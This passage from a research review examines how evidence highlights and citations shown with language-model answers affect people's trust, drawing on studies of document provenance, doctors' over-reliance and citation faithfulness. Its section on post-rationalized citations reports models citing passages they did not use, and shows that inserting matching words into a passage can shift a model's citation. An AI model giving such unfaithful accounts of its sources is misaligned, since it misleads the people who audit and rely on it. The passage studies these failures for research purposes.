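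Five computer science students tested the method on 100 claims. They reached the right verdict 94% of the time with ranked evidence and 74% of the time with a fixed selection made by a language model. They also read fewer sentences with ranking (an average of 2.48, against 3.85). Most of the difference in accuracy came from claims they couldn't decide, which made up 5% of cases with ranking and 23% with the fixed selection. With ranking, they could keep reading until they had enough evidence, but the fixed selection gave them nothing more to read. The ability to read more may therefore have mattered more than the order.

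The experiment had no condition without evidence, and it left out claims that the available sentences could neither support nor refute. Its results are a reasonable argument for letting readers ask for more evidence, but it is a weak test of over-reliance because wrong verdicts were rare with both displays.

### Keeping only what reproduces the answer

Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, take a different approach with a system called BLIP. They work with journalists who use language models to extract officers' names from police records, one of which runs to 35 pages. BLIP looks for a small part of the document from which the same model gives the same answer. If L is the model, T the document, Q the question and P the selected part, the requirement is that

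L(P, Q) means the same as L(T, Q)

BLIP divides the document into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance. Starting with the highest-ranked blocks, it looks for a set that reproduces the answer. It then deletes sentences from that set until removing any one of those left would change the answer. The remaining sentences typically make up 3% to 12% of the document, and finding them costs slightly more than asking the original question.

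Asking the model which sentences its answer came from is less reliable. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4o this, the sentences it named were enough to reproduce the answer only 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the dataset.

Eight people rated the usefulness of evidence selected for questions about four documents. BLIP's selections averaged 4.75 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for passages chosen by similarity. The study didn't test whether BLIP would help people catch wrong answers. One participant wanted highlights within the longer selections to show which part of the answer each sentence supported.

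BLIP guarantees only that the text reproduces the answer, which is weaker than supporting it. In one example, the question is when a scientific paper came out. One of the passages that reproduce the right year is a reference-list entry for a different paper. The model gives the year in that entry as its answer, but the entry is no evidence of when the first paper came out. Lin and colleagues accept that only a person can finally judge whether a passage supports the answer, so BLIP can also show several passages for the reader to compare.

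If the model's answer is wrong, BLIP will find text that reproduces the wrong answer. This could be useful, because an alert reader may see that the text doesn't support the answer. But a reader who assumes that a "verifiable" passage proves the answer could be misled.

### The right topic but no proof

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much harm this kind of mistake can do. The study gave 46 doctors 16 questions each about skin conditions. The doctors answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with extracts from guidelines and textbooks. They rated whether each extract supported the model's answer before deciding whether to change their own.

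The extracts had highlights on the relevant sentences. The same language model had chosen these sentences without seeing its earlier answer. This was a good precaution, because the model couldn't simply pick sentences that favoured that answer. However, it marked sentences relevant to the question or to any of the possible answers, and relevant sentences don't necessarily prove anything.

The physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their mistakes and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. The results depended strongly on whether they thought at least one extract supported the model.

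| | No extract seemed supportive | At least one seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician switched | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept their answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

Trusting a supportive extract was reasonable on average. When most raters thought that at least one extract supported the model's answer, the model was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But physicians had no reliable way to recognise when a supported answer was wrong. An extract might cover the right disease and drug but lack the detail needed to choose between two treatments. Chanda and colleagues argue that such an extract can be more dangerous than no source at all, because it makes the answer look checkable.

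The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The researchers also didn't control which extracts seemed supportive, so physicians who already found the answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it. Since every extract had highlights, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the highlights from that of the text itself.

### Did the model use the passage it marked?

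A passage may support the answer without having helped produce it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) distinguishes a correct citation, whose source supports the claim, from a faithful one, whose source the model used to produce the claim. If a model generates a fact from its training and then cites a document that confirms it, the citation is correct but unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easy it is to get a model to cite a different passage. A model answered a question from five passages and cited one for each sentence of its answer. The researchers then copied four words from the answer into a passage that the model had not cited, and asked again. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to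 a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

The citation moved to the altered passage in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a fourth set based on other web pages. Other researchers had trained three versions of the model to search for correct answers, and these did no better overall. The test could only detect changes of about 7 percentage points or more, so a smaller improvement is possible.

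This model was small and fairly old, and stronger ones may be less susceptible. The added words also made the wrong passage look a little more like evidence. Still, the test shows that matching words can determine a citation. A citation that doesn't change isn't necessarily faithful either, since the model could have chosen it by matching words after writing the answer, and the cited passage may still have been the closest match.

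In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), a model lists the words that mattered to its decision, and the researchers apply the removal test described earlier. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that such tests are unreliable for language models, because removing even a comma can change the output, and doubts that models' explanations come from real introspection. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that models' accounts of their own decisions helped other models predict the explaining models' behavior in new cases. With the best explanations, the predicting models corrected about a third of their errors. The explanations therefore contain some real information about the models, although the study tested general explanations rather than highlights.

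Someone checking an answer can confirm from the article that Ledger played the Joker, whether or not the model used that text. Highlights that don't reflect what the model used are mainly a problem for people auditing the model.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, 2026) offers a partial remedy. Its method removes the parts of the input that the model's explanation didn't mention, then asks the question again, so the new answer can't depend on the removed parts. This made explanations more faithful on two datasets, and the same step could work for highlights. But if the model didn't highlight the deciding passage the first time, as with the third field goal, removing the unmarked text would make the wrong answer harder to correct.

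### Attempts to reduce over-reliance

One remedy is to mark what is missing as well as what is there. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this for questions about scientific papers. A language model breaks the papers and the answer into separate claims, and the software matches the answer's claims with those from the papers. The display marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support and lists claims from the papers that the answer leaves out.

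Twenty-six researchers used PaperTrail and an ordinary interface with citations to edit text that a language model had written. They trusted the model significantly less after using PaperTrail, but did not change its text significantly more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues think people kept relying on the text because they had little time and editing it properly was hard work. Participants also found the display cluttered.

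*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes another proposal, Miller's Evaluative AI, which shows evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to the user instead of recommending a single answer. In the field goals example, the system would have to search for evidence that the answer was three as well as two. This seems well suited to the problem if the model can find the opposing evidence. But the display would also take longer to read, which could cancel out the time that highlights save.

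However, the same paper cites a 2025 experiment by Kim et al. (a different Kim from the matching study) in which over-reliance was lower when answers listed sources. People in that experiment could check the answer by following links to outside material, whereas readers who see a highlight chosen by the model may think they don't need to check. No study here compares links with highlights directly, so the difference in tasks could also explain the results.

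Chanda and colleagues suggest three safeguards for future tests. The software could warn the reader when its search found little, state whether a source proves the answer or is only on the same topic, or require a check before the reader changes their answer. Requiring a check may not be enough, because the physicians in their study already had to rate every extract before revising an answer, and they still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where wrong advice seemed to have support. A stricter check could require the reader to name the exact words that rule out the other options.

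To find out what helps people check answers, Chanda and colleagues propose pairing both correct and wrong answers with supporting evidence, evidence that only matches the topic, contradicting evidence, or no evidence. Researchers could also show the same passages without highlights, to separate the effect of the highlights from that of the passages.
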